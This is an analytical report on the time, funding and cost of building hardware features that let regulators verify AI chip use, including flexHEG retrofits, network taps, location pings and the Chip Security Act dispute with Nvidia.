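Nobody knows how well a retrofitted enclosure would withstand an attack by a state. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody has publicly broken them. But Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at an unknown cost per device.

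### The estimate in person-years

Petrie and Aarne break the development work into four projects for a group outside the chip industry. They chose a tamper-evident enclosure because it needs less new technology than one that destroys the accelerator.

| Project | Work | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Adapt existing tamper-evident methods to data centres | 2 to 10 |
| Guarantee processor | Analyse existing processors | 2 to 4 |
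| Guarantee processor | Design an open-source processor | 10 to 40 |
| Record of computations | Build a description language, a checking system and translation tools | About 24 |
| Automated checks | Basic rules | 4 |
| Automated checks | Advanced rules | 10 or more |
| **Total before integration** | | **About 52 to 92** |

The high total of 92 person-years counts "10 or more" as 10, so it is not an upper limit. The range for designing the processor accounts for 30 of the 40 person-years between the low and high totals. The processor needs a lot of computing power for a security chip, and it should encrypt 800 gigabits of network traffic per second or be able to control hardware that does. Engineers could start from OpenTitan, though that is a much simpler chip.

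The record of computations is the most ambitious research project of the four. While the accelerator works, the developer's software declares each operation, and the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample to check the declarations. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to recheck the work of one of that chip's 192 main computing units.

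If the processor rechecked one operation in 192 at random, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of about 575 false declarations. Petrie and Aarne assume roughly ten operations a second, so an owner who falsified every declaration would reach that number in about a minute. This works only if the processor sees the true contents of the accelerator's memory, and the owner may be able to fake what it sees.

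At about a kilobyte per operation, the record for 100,000 accelerators would also grow by a gigabyte every second, far too much for each processor to store. The automated checks therefore have to work on summaries or on pieces of the record spread across many machines. Basic checks would count operations or linked accelerators, while advanced ones would be designed to determine, for example, whether a developer is using reinforcement learning or ran its safety tests properly.

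About 38 of the person-years are for the record and the checks, which are mostly mathematics and software. AI tools for writing and testing code have improved since April 2025, so this part of the estimate may now be too high. These tools will do less to shorten the physical tests of an enclosure.

Converting the total to money requires an assumption about pay. In 2024, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* advertised a software engineering job at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. A salary of $300,000, plus a third for benefits, offices and equipment, comes to $400,000 per person-year.

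| Cost per person-year | 52 person-years | 92 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $10.4 million | $18.4 million |
| $400,000 | $20.8 million | $36.8 million |
| $600,000 | $31.2 million | $55.2 million |

Petrie and Aarne budget $10 million to $100 million for the whole effort. The bottom of that range would cover the low estimate of person-years only if each cost about $190,000, which is low for experienced chip designers. At $400,000 per person-year, the top would leave more than $60 million after paying for all 92 person-years. Some of that would be needed for integration, test chips, accelerators to experiment on and outside attack teams, none of which the person-years fully cover. A budget of $30 million to $60 million therefore seems more realistic than either end of the range, though it would cover only development and not the separate cost of equipping millions of accelerators.

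### Two to four years, if integration is easy

Petrie and Aarne think deployment could happen within 2 to 4 years of the start of a major project if the parts are easy to integrate with modern accelerators, either as a firmware update or a retrofit. They do not say how many accelerators would have the system by then.

The person-year estimates fit that range. A team of 25 would need 2.1 to 3.7 years for the four projects if it could divide the work perfectly, which would leave little time for integration. A team of 50 would in theory need half as long, but the projects depend on one another. The automated checks depend on the record of computations, which depends on a trustworthy processor, which depends on the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne would start all four projects at once and test early versions of the software on ordinary programmable network cards.

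Reaching the low end probably means reprogramming existing network cards, since a new processor has to be designed and manufactured. But existing cards are proprietary, and a rival state has little reason to trust them. A fast retrofit may therefore be good enough for a domestic regulator but unacceptable under a treaty, and treaty use was the main reason for a separate, auditable processor.

Integration could fail if accelerators need repairs too often for a sealed enclosure to be practical, or if their memory changes too quickly for the guarantee processor to check it at the right moment. It could also fail because large cloud companies have their own network hardware and software, which they could probably replace with a flexHEG version, but at a high cost.

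If integration proves too hard, accelerator designers would have to build the system into their chips themselves, and everyone else would have to wait for the new chips. The designers could still reuse the processor design and the checking software. Petrie and Aarne also suggest an easier target that keeps the enclosure and the processor but replaces the full record with software that estimates the type of workload from signs such as power use, though this software is easier to fool.

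### Faster estimates for simpler devices

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about separate devices. Their Oxford-led report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), estimates that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy. New features inside the chip would need several years to reach a meaningful share of AI computing power.

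Their devices could be quicker to develop than a guarantee processor because they do less. In one scheme, hardware on the network records a cryptographic commitment to all the traffic. This commitment is a short code that reveals nothing about the data but lets the data centre's owner prove later that the data has not changed. The owner keeps the data. To check compliance with a rule, both states use a neutral data centre they have built and secured together. The owner enters the data, the computers there confirm that it matches the commitments and run the tests, and only the results leave the facility.

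The device doesn't have to understand the workload, and its chips could come from older factories that both sides can watch. But the estimate of several months covers only the devices. The states also have to build the neutral data centre, inspect the equipment and agree on the tests. Harack and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about the difficulty, cost and time of using the network scheme on a large scale.

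For the whole system, the report says that verifying rules on data-centre computation appears possible "within a few years" if states make a serious effort. A summary table rates such rules as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That is slightly longer than Petrie and Aarne's 2 to 4 years, but it covers more, including inspections and the neutral data centre. Both estimates count from the start of a large effort, which someone would first have to decide to fund.

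*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification and treats the flexHEG as a kind of network tap, a device that copies or samples the data passing between machines. The other five layers are security features inside chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state could sign a treaty before the flexHEG is ready. The personnel-based layers need the least preparation, but it is unclear how well they work against a state that picks a small, loyal team.

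The paper lists research problems and proposes an order for working on them. For network taps, someone has to design the device, build small computing clusters that both sides can secure, and find a way to show from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared work. The last problem is unsolved. The strongest taps, which monitor traffic between individual chips, would also require new versions of the hardware that carries that traffic. Even at the server level, a tap would receive about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only samples.

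It recommends development and pilot programmes first, then attack tests by the best available teams, and only then manufacture and adoption. Petrie and Aarne suggest attack tests in three of their four projects, all except the record of computations, but they leave tests of the complete system as follow-up work. If those tests and the resulting repairs took a year, the 2 to 4 years would become 3 to 5. Manufacture could add more time, because accurate checks might need one device per accelerator, which means millions of them.

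These three works broadly agree that separate devices can arrive before new chips, but they are not independent of each other. Aarne is also an author of the Oxford report, and the flexHEG overview and the six-layer paper both thank Ben Harack, the Oxford report's lead author, for comments.

### Giving up on a shared processor

The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that researchers should stop trying to build a processor that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would accept, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker can hide a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without altering the circuit's visible layout.

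The essay instead proposes using a passive splitter, an optical device with no software, to send copies of the same light signal to devices belonging to each side. Each side trusts only its own device, and the sides compare results. Guards, cameras and inspections protect the equipment because, according to the essay, tamper protection alone is unlikely to stop a highly capable state in the near future.

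Without a shared guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne's total would fall by 12 to 44 person-years, leaving about 40 to 48. But the new arrangement also requires work, including on the taps and a secure place to examine the data. The owner must also have no other way to move data. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) notes that taps are effective only if they intercept all or almost all communication, so data centres may need further changes to block hidden channels.

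The essay says deployment should take weeks or months, but this is a design requirement rather than an estimate based on a finished device. The requirement explains why the proposal relies on existing parts. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which describes the same system, says engineers could in principle build it from off-the-shelf components. That would remove the wait for a chip factory, but it would still take time to test the system and agree on inspections.

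### Funding, prototypes and the 2027 goal

The first dedicated money for flexHEG research was small compared with the budget in the roadmap. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (where Petrie later worked), and Blake Borgeson. The largest shares were about $1.3 million for two projects at Earendil and $1.2 million for Amodo Design. TamperSec was to receive $461,000, and most of the rest was for university groups.

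Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant records, lists another $500,000 from Tallinn to Saturn Data in 2024 for work on prototypes. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* then invited work on a wider set of features, including offline licensing. The six-layer paper put the expected funding from that call at $2 million to $10 million.

If all of this money went to flexHEG development, it would provide $6.6 million to $14.6 million, enough for about 16 to 37 person-years at $400,000 each. The four projects need 52 to 92 person-years. Companies or governments may be spending more without announcing it. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop some tamper-resistant hardware anyway, to protect their models from theft.

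An existing prototype, described in April 2025, measures an accelerator's power use in detail. It shows that a device can monitor an accelerator from outside. But a power meter can't read the data or stop a forbidden job, so the prototype falls far short of the network-card design.

Papers from 2026 still describe the main parts as proposals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures and small chips that monitor an accelerator's memory traffic among proposed solutions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that full flexHEG systems will come mainly in new chips, with only some functions available as retrofits. This is less optimistic than Petrie and Aarne's roadmap.

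Their goal was to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. By their estimate, even a fully funded project that began when they published would have reached deployment between April 2027 and April 2029. A project that began in December 2026 would reach it between December 2028 and December 2030, so the full design will almost certainly miss the goal.

A simpler version could still be ready in time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure using existing seals, locks and cameras would take 1 to 3 years to develop. Work that began in December 2026 could produce one by the end of 2027, but only if it took the shortest time in that range. Inspectors could combine the enclosure with the attestation that Nvidia's chips already offer, although they would have to trust Nvidia.

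Missing 2027 is less serious for a retrofit than for a feature inside the chip, because a retrofit that arrives in 2029 can still go into machines installed in 2027. But by then there will be many more machines to open, and their owners will have to agree to the downtime.

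## What depends on the chip maker's cooperation

An owner who agrees to a retrofit may still need help from the company that designed the accelerator, which must sign any new firmware and provide the engineers to design any new silicon. Most short lead-time estimates for governance features assume the company is already helping.

### What outsiders can do

Secure boot stops outsiders from installing their own licence check without the signature of the component's maker, which isn't always Nvidia. Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers supply components for each accelerator, so some firmware changes would not need the main designer's help. They also see promise in high-bandwidth memory, because Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to put small processors inside it that could read the accelerator's data directly. However, Nvidia would still decide whose memory to buy.

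The chip maker also has information that outsiders lack. A guarantee processor that rechecks computations has to read the accelerator's memory before the contents change, and Petrie and Aarne list the exact timing of those changes among the main unknowns. Outsiders can measure the timing by running typical workloads and logging the results, but Nvidia's engineers could tell them directly.

A finished feature still needs the chip maker's support. To check an attestation, a verifier needs the chip's public key, which normally comes from the manufacturer. Nvidia lets customers check attestations offline against a local table of keys. A verifier with a copy of the table could keep checking the chips listed in it, but would need new entries for new chips.

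Under Petrie and Aarne's roadmap, developers outside the chip maker would build the enclosure, an open-source processor and the software that checks computations. CNAS proposed putting the security module on the chip, which would leave outside developers much less to do than the roadmap, where the guarantee processor sits beside the chip.

Outsiders can also run the servers for location checks. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run them, to avoid conflicts of interest. Outside researchers can test security too, perhaps for the prizes that CNAS proposed.

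Some methods don't involve the chip itself. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments of servers and chips from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. These devices can lead investigators to a smuggler, but they are useless once someone finds them or unpacks the chips.

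Working without the chip maker usually means depending more on the data centre's operator. Petrie and Aarne expect that putting a new component into major data centres would take substantial cooperation from whoever normally manages that component, and that a network card would take more cooperation than a server-management module. A willing operator can make large changes, as Amazon did with its network cards, but an operator with something to hide is unlikely to make them voluntarily.

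### The estimates without the maker

| Feature | Published estimate | If the maker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Location check in software | About 6 to 12 months | Similar, for owners who volunteer |
| Operating licence in firmware | 12 months at best (Petrie), or 1 to 3 years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*) | No date |
| Tamper protection in the chip | 18 months to 4 years (CNAS) | No date |
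| FlexHEG built into the accelerator | 3.7 to 7.9 years (Petrie and Aarne) | No date |
| FlexHEG retrofit | 2 to 4 years (Petrie and Aarne) | Similar if outsiders can integrate it, otherwise no date |
| Enclosure with seals, locks and cameras | 1 to 3 years (Petrie and Aarne) | Similar, if the operator agrees |
| Separate network devices | As little as several months (Harack and colleagues) | Similar, if the operator agrees |

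"No date" means that the decision stage, which comes before design and manufacture, has no known end.

The lower figure for location checks comes from IAPS, which estimated that the feature could take as little as six months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The upper figure is the one-year limit that Avellar and Grunewald set for near-term methods. Sources disagree about how much Nvidia would have to do. AI Frontiers described a firmware update that only Nvidia could issue, while IAPS thought a software-only solution was feasible. Transformer also describes a demonstration on H100s that used rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that outsiders could build much of a voluntary system around the chip's existing ability to sign messages.

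Physical inspections are still possible if nobody can use pings. But Tavenner reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

The retrofit estimate changes most if integration fails. If outsiders work for two years before finding that they can't integrate the system, and the maker then builds it into new chips, the total becomes 5.7 to 9.9 years, less any time the maker saves by reusing the outsiders' designs. The total would be longer if the maker didn't agree to start on the day the retrofit failed.

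### The dispute over feasibility

A chip maker might refuse because the work is too hard or because it doesn't want the feature. Public statements about the Chip Security Act give some evidence about which reason applies, at least for location checks.

On 3 March 2026 John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American chip trade group, came out against the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), he opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He was objecting to compulsory features on the chip, though later news summaries applied his adjectives to chip tracking in general. The bill allows other methods. The version that a House committee passed later in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), also counts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism.

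The mechanisms have been only partly tested. Semiconductor Engineering calls the methods for locating chips mature, and prototypes exist. But a prototype in a cooperative data centre doesn't show how the method would perform across millions of chips, some of them held by smugglers. CSET judged ping-based checks feasible at a "non-trivial" cost and warned that their shortcomings had received too little attention.

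Neuffer's claim of "potentially infeasible" has less support, since he named no missing component or failed test. His statement is weak evidence about whether the engineering is feasible, though it is good evidence that the industry opposed a mandate. He was also speaking for a whole industry, and a rule that Nvidia could meet easily might be harder for a company whose chips can't sign messages.

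Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, gave a different account in November. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

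If Foster's account is accurate, people speaking for Nvidia saw no technical barrier. The account doesn't show how long the work would take or how well the result would resist a smuggler. It is also unclear what "this" covered, since the bill would allow inspections or company declarations as well as pings. Foster has designed chips himself, so he probably understood what he heard. But he is not a neutral witness. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that he was planning legislation on chip tracking before the bill was introduced.

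There is stronger evidence from Nvidia, which publicly acknowledged that it could develop a way to send location data, as AI Frontiers reported in May 2025. Two groups that support the bill make similar claims about Nvidia's position, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, but these add little because they may rely on the same acknowledgement. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia then built optional software that could indicate which country a chip is in.

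That shows Nvidia can offer a rough, voluntary location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* still calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, but much of its argument is about the value of the data, since a location means little unless one knows who is using the chip. None of these statements shows whether makers could deliver operating licences or tamper protection on the published schedules.

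There is less evidence about other makers. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft and other security breaches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This is easier for Google than for Nvidia because Google both designs its chips and runs the data centres that hold them. Amazon also does both, so it could probably track its chips too. CNAS lists AMD among the firms whose chips have many of the functions needed for on-chip governance, but that doesn't mean AMD would be willing to use them for a regulator.

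### Incentives and engineering time

If chip makers can build at least the simpler features, the arrival date may depend more on their incentives than on how long the engineering takes. The short estimates assume that a maker is actively working on the feature, and makers do that work only when a law or the prospect of profit gives them a reason.

The first premise is true of the estimates for firmware and new silicon, but not of those for seals, cameras or separate network devices. Those need a willing operator, and operators have incentives too. The premise is more likely to hold if it refers to whoever controls the hardware, not only the maker.

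One objection to the second premise is that companies have acted without a law requiring them to. Google reportedly tracks its own chips, and Nvidia wrote its location software while the bill was still before Congress. Both had business reasons, and even DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which opposes the mandate, grants that there are "valid commercial reasons" for location verification. But if every voluntary act counts as profit-seeking, no evidence could disprove the premise, and it can't help predict what companies will do.

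A feature that customers don't want is a better test. Nvidia has built location checks into a tool that helps customers monitor their chips, but it has publicly rejected kill switches, which would mainly serve a regulator. This fits the premise, although two decisions by one company are weak evidence. The threat of a law may also be enough to make a chip maker cooperate. Nvidia was privately demonstrating its software within months after the bill was introduced, but customers' interest in monitoring could also explain that.

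Whether most of the lead time is spent waiting for the chip maker to start depends on the feature. If a maker has a one-in-four chance each year of finding a reason to start, the average wait is four years. A firmware feature that takes one year to develop would then arrive after five years on average, most of them spent waiting. FlexHEG hardware built into the accelerator takes 5.8 years at the midpoint of Petrie and Aarne's range, so it would arrive after 9.8 years on average, most of them spent on engineering and replacing old chips. Raising the yearly chance to one in two would bring both dates forward by two years, twice the firmware feature's development time.

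Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025 and were still negotiating over it 18 months later, in November 2026. That is three times the shortest estimate for adding location checks, but half the shortest time calculated earlier for selling a chip with new tamper protection, which was three years if the CNAS range covers only research and development.

Incentives and engineering also affect each other. A company that stands to gain a large market can assign more engineers, although it can't make a factory process wafers much faster. The bill Rehman quotes would require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, so a working prototype from outsiders could widen what regulators can demand, even without a chip maker's help.

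### Rewarding makers with access to markets

In 2024, CNAS proposed rewarding chip makers through what it called an advance export market commitment. The Commerce Department would first work out who might attack a chip in each export market and which security features would stop them. It would then promise chip makers future access to a market if they put those features in their controlled products. It could promise to relax its usual refusal of licences for lower-risk customers in China, to replace broad controls with narrower ones on particular users and uses, or not to extend export controls to more countries.

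The CNAS plan is modeled on the advance market commitment for vaccines, in which a government guarantees a market for a product before anyone has developed it. With vaccines, the government usually pays for the doses. Under the CNAS plan, other customers would buy the chips, and the government would only have to allow the sale.

The reward could easily exceed the development cost. AI Frontiers describes a smuggling deal involving more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million, or roughly $37,000 each. At that price, about 2,700 extra sales would bring in $100 million, the top of Petrie and Aarne's budget for developing a flexHEG retrofit. Only part of that revenue would be profit, and the security hardware would add to the cost of each chip, but the operator of one large data centre can buy many times that number of chips.

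The weakness is that a firm might not believe the promise. Vaccine commitments are binding contracts, but a government can change export controls whenever it thinks national security requires it. If a feature takes three years to reach customers, a different president could easily be in office by then.

The promise of market access also loses value if firms can get that access without adding security features. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told Transformer that White House policy had shifted towards protecting American chip firms' market share, and the government had already relaxed controls on certain Nvidia chips.

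The US government tried a related idea in 2024, when BIS created a programme that let foreign data centres receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they passed a security review. The programme rewarded operators for securing their sites but did not require chip designers to build anything. The Chip Security Act would require a report on more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but the report would not commit the government to opening any market.

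Foster plans to rely on compulsion. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs.

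## Development, per-chip and running costs

A governance feature has three kinds of cost, whether a chip maker adds it for profit or because a law like Foster's requires it. The maker pays engineers to design the feature, buyers pay for whatever it adds to each chip, and an operator or a government pays to run it while the chips are in use. An estimate that covers only one of these costs can be a small fraction of the total.

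### Three kinds of cost

Development covers designing and testing the feature, and it costs the same whether the maker sells a thousand chips or ten million. The added cost per chip covers extra silicon, sensors, enclosures and factory steps. Running costs recur every year and include servers, electricity, repairs and staff. Over a chip's working life, the costs add up as follows:

cost per chip = (development ÷ number of chips) + added hardware + (yearly running cost per chip × years in use)

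Suppose a feature costs $100 million to develop, the top of Petrie and Aarne's budget for a flexHEG retrofit. Suppose also that it adds $300 of hardware to each chip and costs $20 per chip per year to run, and that the chips last three years.

| Chips sold | Development per chip | Hardware per chip | Running cost over three years | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $300 | $60 | $10,360 |
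| 100,000 | $1,000 | $300 | $60 | $1,360 |
| 2 million | $50 | $300 | $60 | $410 |

IAPS's upper estimate of Nvidia's H100 shipments in 2024 is 2 million chips. At that volume, the $300 of hardware per chip costs buyers $600 million in total, compared with $100 million for development. Development is nearly the whole cost when few chips are made, but the smallest part of it at 2 million.

The development cost per chip is the total development cost divided by the number of chips. Dividing by H100-equivalents instead would understate the cost, because one new chip counts as more than one H100.

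The same rule would cost small firms much more per chip. A designer that spends $100 million on development and sells 50,000 accelerators would spend $2,000 per chip. It could avoid much of that cost by sharing an open design, as the companies behind Caliptra do, but it would still have to fit the design into its own chips. Some of the work also recurs, since a maker that launches a new chip every year has to fit and test the feature each time.

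### Designing a chip and adding a block

International Business Strategies, a chip-industry consultancy, estimated that designing a chip for a 5-nanometre process costs about $540 million, compared with about $30 million for the older 65-nanometre process. The estimate covers architecture, licensed blocks, verification, physical layout, software, prototypes and tests of the finished silicon. TSMC makes the H100 on a version of its 5-nanometre process.

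Nvidia's own figure is much higher. In March 2024 Jensen Huang told CNBC that the company had spent about $10 billion on research and development for Blackwell, and that each chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. He was probably counting far more than one chip design, since a new Nvidia generation also needs networking chips, servers and software. If Nvidia sells 5 million Blackwell GPUs, the $10 billion comes to $2,000 per GPU.

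Adding a block costs far less than designing a whole chip. Petrie and Aarne allow 10 to 40 person-years for designing a guarantee processor. At $400,000 per person-year, that would cost $4 million to $16 million, or roughly 1 to 3% of the consultancy's figure for a whole chip.

The block is cheap because the maker would pay for most of the surrounding work anyway, including photomasks, test wafers, design software and a team to check the finished chip. The block adds the cost of its own design, its connections to the rest of the chip, some firmware, and tests of how everything works together. Petrie's off-switch would cost more than expected for its size, because its blocks are spread across the whole chip.

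Delaying a chip can cost more than designing the security feature. At the end of 2023, Nvidia was selling 422,000 H100s and H200s a quarter, which at $30,000 each would bring in about $12.7 billion. If a late security block held up one quarter's sales by three months, the delay would cost about $250 million at an 8% annual cost of capital, more than 15 times the high estimate for designing the guarantee processor. Sales of older chips would offset part of the loss, but a chip maker still has good reason to worry more about its schedule than about design costs.

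Physical protection also has to be tested for false alarms. A six-month test of the false-alarm rate would need 6,000 chips, which would cost $210 million at $35,000 each, twice the top of the flexHEG budget range. The chips could do ordinary work during the test, so the maker would not have to write off their cost, but it would have to find customers willing to accept the risk of false alarms.

### What buyers might accept

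Petrie and Aarne set a design goal that flexHEG hardware should not add significantly to the total cost of a data centre. Their "rough guess" is that an extra cost of 1 to 2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if developers need the hardware to satisfy regulations, and 20% if it has high-level support. They do not estimate how much the hardware would add to the price of a chip.

Converting them into dollars requires a cost per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of Colossus, xAI's data centre with 200,000 AI chips, at $7 billion. That comes to $35,000 per chip, in the middle of Huang's price range for Blackwell. Older chips can be cheaper. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each.

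| Acceptable increase | Chip costing $25,000 | Chip costing $35,000 | All of Colossus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $250 | $350 | $70 million |
| 2% | $500 | $700 | $140 million |
| 5% | $1,250 | $1,750 | $350 million |
| 20% | $5,000 | $7,000 | $1.4 billion |

These amounts are slightly lower than what Petrie and Aarne had in mind, because a data centre's total cost also includes the building and its power supply. Even so, 1% of the hardware cost of this one data centre would exceed the $30 million to $60 million that seems realistic for developing the whole flexHEG retrofit. The 20% tolerance comes to $1.4 billion, enough for xAI to have bought another 40,000 chips.

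The cost of extra silicon should fall well within the lowest tolerance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* estimates that high-bandwidth memory made up about two-thirds of what makers spent on AI chip components in late 2025, up from around half in early 2024, so the main computing silicon accounts for less than a third of that spending. Petrie's 10,000 authorisation blocks would take up 0.5% of the H100's transistors. Even if components made up the whole price of a $35,000 chip, that much extra silicon would cost less than $60.

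The computing power lost to security blocks may cost more than the silicon they occupy. The largest accelerator chips are already close to the maximum area that a lithography machine can print at once, so the blocks might have to replace computing circuits. Losing 0.5% of a $35,000 chip's computing power would cost the buyer $175.

The same method gives a price for encryption, using Petrie and Aarne's estimates of the computing power it would take on an H100. For a $35,000 chip, the costs are:

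- $175 to encrypt traffic on the link to the network
- $1,050 to encrypt traffic between neighbouring GPUs
- $3,850 to encrypt traffic to memory

Only encrypting network traffic fits within the 1 to 2% tolerance. Encrypting traffic between GPUs fits within 5%, and encrypting memory traffic needs the 20% tolerance. Dedicated encryption circuits, like those in modern network cards, could lower all three overheads.

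Sealed enclosures have a less obvious cost because each rack needs spare accelerators to keep working while sealed. A rack of 72 GPUs at $35,000 each costs about $2.5 million, so a 1 to 2% increase would allow about $25,000 to $50,000 for the enclosure, sensors, guarantee processors and spares. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, two spares would be enough for about 92% of racks to last three years. Two spares cost $70,000, or 2.8% of the price of the rack, excluding the enclosure. A sealed rack is therefore unlikely to meet the 1 to 2% target unless the enclosure allows some repairs.

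### A $2 chip and a $35,000 chip

Percentages like these apply only to chips of similar price. In 2020 Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon studied what it would take to build location tracking into the company's chips, using isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor's plant for the final programming and testing. He told Semiconductor Engineering that this approach would have turned a $2 microcontroller, a small processor of the kind found in household appliances, into a $5 one.

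The extra $3 came from Infineon having to order a minimum quantity, guarantee to keep the rooms fully busy, and pay a much higher rate than normal for the rooms and their machines. Infineon dropped the idea and now puts a cryptographic key in each chip at the factory. Customers can use the key to confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody tampered with it on the way, but they can't use it to confirm where the chip is now.

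The $3 increase was 150%. Programming a key into an expensive chip takes roughly the same steps as programming one into a cheap chip, so the same $3 would add less than 0.01% to the cost of a $35,000 accelerator. Applying the percentage instead would add an absurd $52,500.

Secure programming may cost more for an accelerator than the $3 for Infineon's microcontroller, because accelerators are more complicated to test and are made in smaller numbers, so each chip carries more of the fixed cost. A secure room that costs $3 million a year adds $3 per chip if it handles a million chips a year, and $30 if it handles 100,000. Even if secure programming cost 100 times as much for an accelerator as for the microcontroller, the $300 would be less than 1% of the accelerator's price. Nvidia has already paid for some of this work, since it burns a private key into every H100.

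Two per cent of a $2 chip is 4 cents, which would pay for almost no security. A rule that is affordable for data-centre chips could make cheap chips unsellable if lawmakers wrote it broadly enough to cover both.

### Running costs inside the data centre

Colossus used 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each chip would cost about $1,050 a year, so a governance feature that raised power use by 1% would add about $10 per chip a year. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, the extra electricity would cost $2.1 million a year. Over three years, it would cost less than a tenth of the 1% allowance for hardware.

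Idle time is more expensive. A $35,000 chip that lasts three years costs its owner about $32 a day, whether or not it is working. If a faulty licence stopped 100,000 chips for one day, the owner would lose about $3.2 million in chip value, plus any penalties owed to customers. For operating licences and tamper-responsive enclosures, reliability may therefore matter more than the price of the parts. Location checks carry less of this risk because a failed check does not have to stop the chip.

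### The price of checking locations

In 2024, IAPS estimated that location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The total depends mainly on the number of landmark servers, and IAPS thought several dozen at most would cover the world. In a footnote, it gave "extremely tentative" costs of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it.

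At those prices, 36 servers would cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years, which agrees with the headline figure. Over five years, the high end would rise to about $1.3 million. The headline figure is therefore reasonable for a small network but leaves little room for additions.

IAPS kept the network small partly by choosing the easy task of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. A few landmarks would be enough for all of South America, because a chip there is far from China and Russia. In East Asia, a single landmark might cover only one large city and its surroundings. Regulators might need several landmarks in each city of interest to identify which data centre a chip is in, or to resist an owner who manipulates the timing.

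The estimate also leaves out the work on the chips themselves. IAPS lists secure key storage, a firmware update and a program to communicate with the landmarks, but does not price any of them. Its figure is almost entirely running costs, plus some equipment bought at the start, and should not be read as the cost of developing the feature.

### How CSET compared pings with inspections

CSET compared five kinds of method before arriving at a cost that it called "feasible but non-trivial". The methods were physical inspections, inspections by mail or by video, inventory-management tools and geolocation. CSET judged each by whether outsiders could verify the result, how accurate and secure it was, and whether regulators could repeat it. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation passed.

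CSET then ran simulations, and inspections did not beat pings in any of them. Tavenner reports that, for each of more than 10 million scenarios, CSET modelled the cost of both methods and the number of diverted chips each would be expected to detect.

A hypothetical example shows why pings have the advantage. Suppose BIS oversees 1,000 foreign data centres, and 20 of them have secretly sent their chips elsewhere. A visit costs $20,000 and always reveals whether the chips are still there. If inspectors choose sites at random, they find one smuggler per 50 visits on average, at a cost of $1 million. A ping system that costs $10 million a year and detects half of the smugglers would find ten, also at $1 million each.

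If the numbers of data centres and smugglers both doubled, inspectors would still need 50 visits to find each smuggler, so the cost per smuggler found would stay at $1 million. The ping system would find 20 smugglers for nearly the same $10 million, so its cost per smuggler found would fall to about $500,000. This fits CSET's judgement that pings scale better as companies deploy more chips. In this example, inspections would be cheaper in a small enough market, but CSET found no such case within the range it tested.

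If CSET's assumptions are sound, the result is strong evidence for ranking pings above the other method. Each of the ten million scenarios is a different combination of assumptions, and simulating more of them cannot correct an assumption they all share. The ranking is less sensitive to the biggest unknown, the scale of smuggling. Tavenner mentions one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If the true number were twice as high, both methods would find roughly twice as many chips for the same money, and pings would still rank higher.

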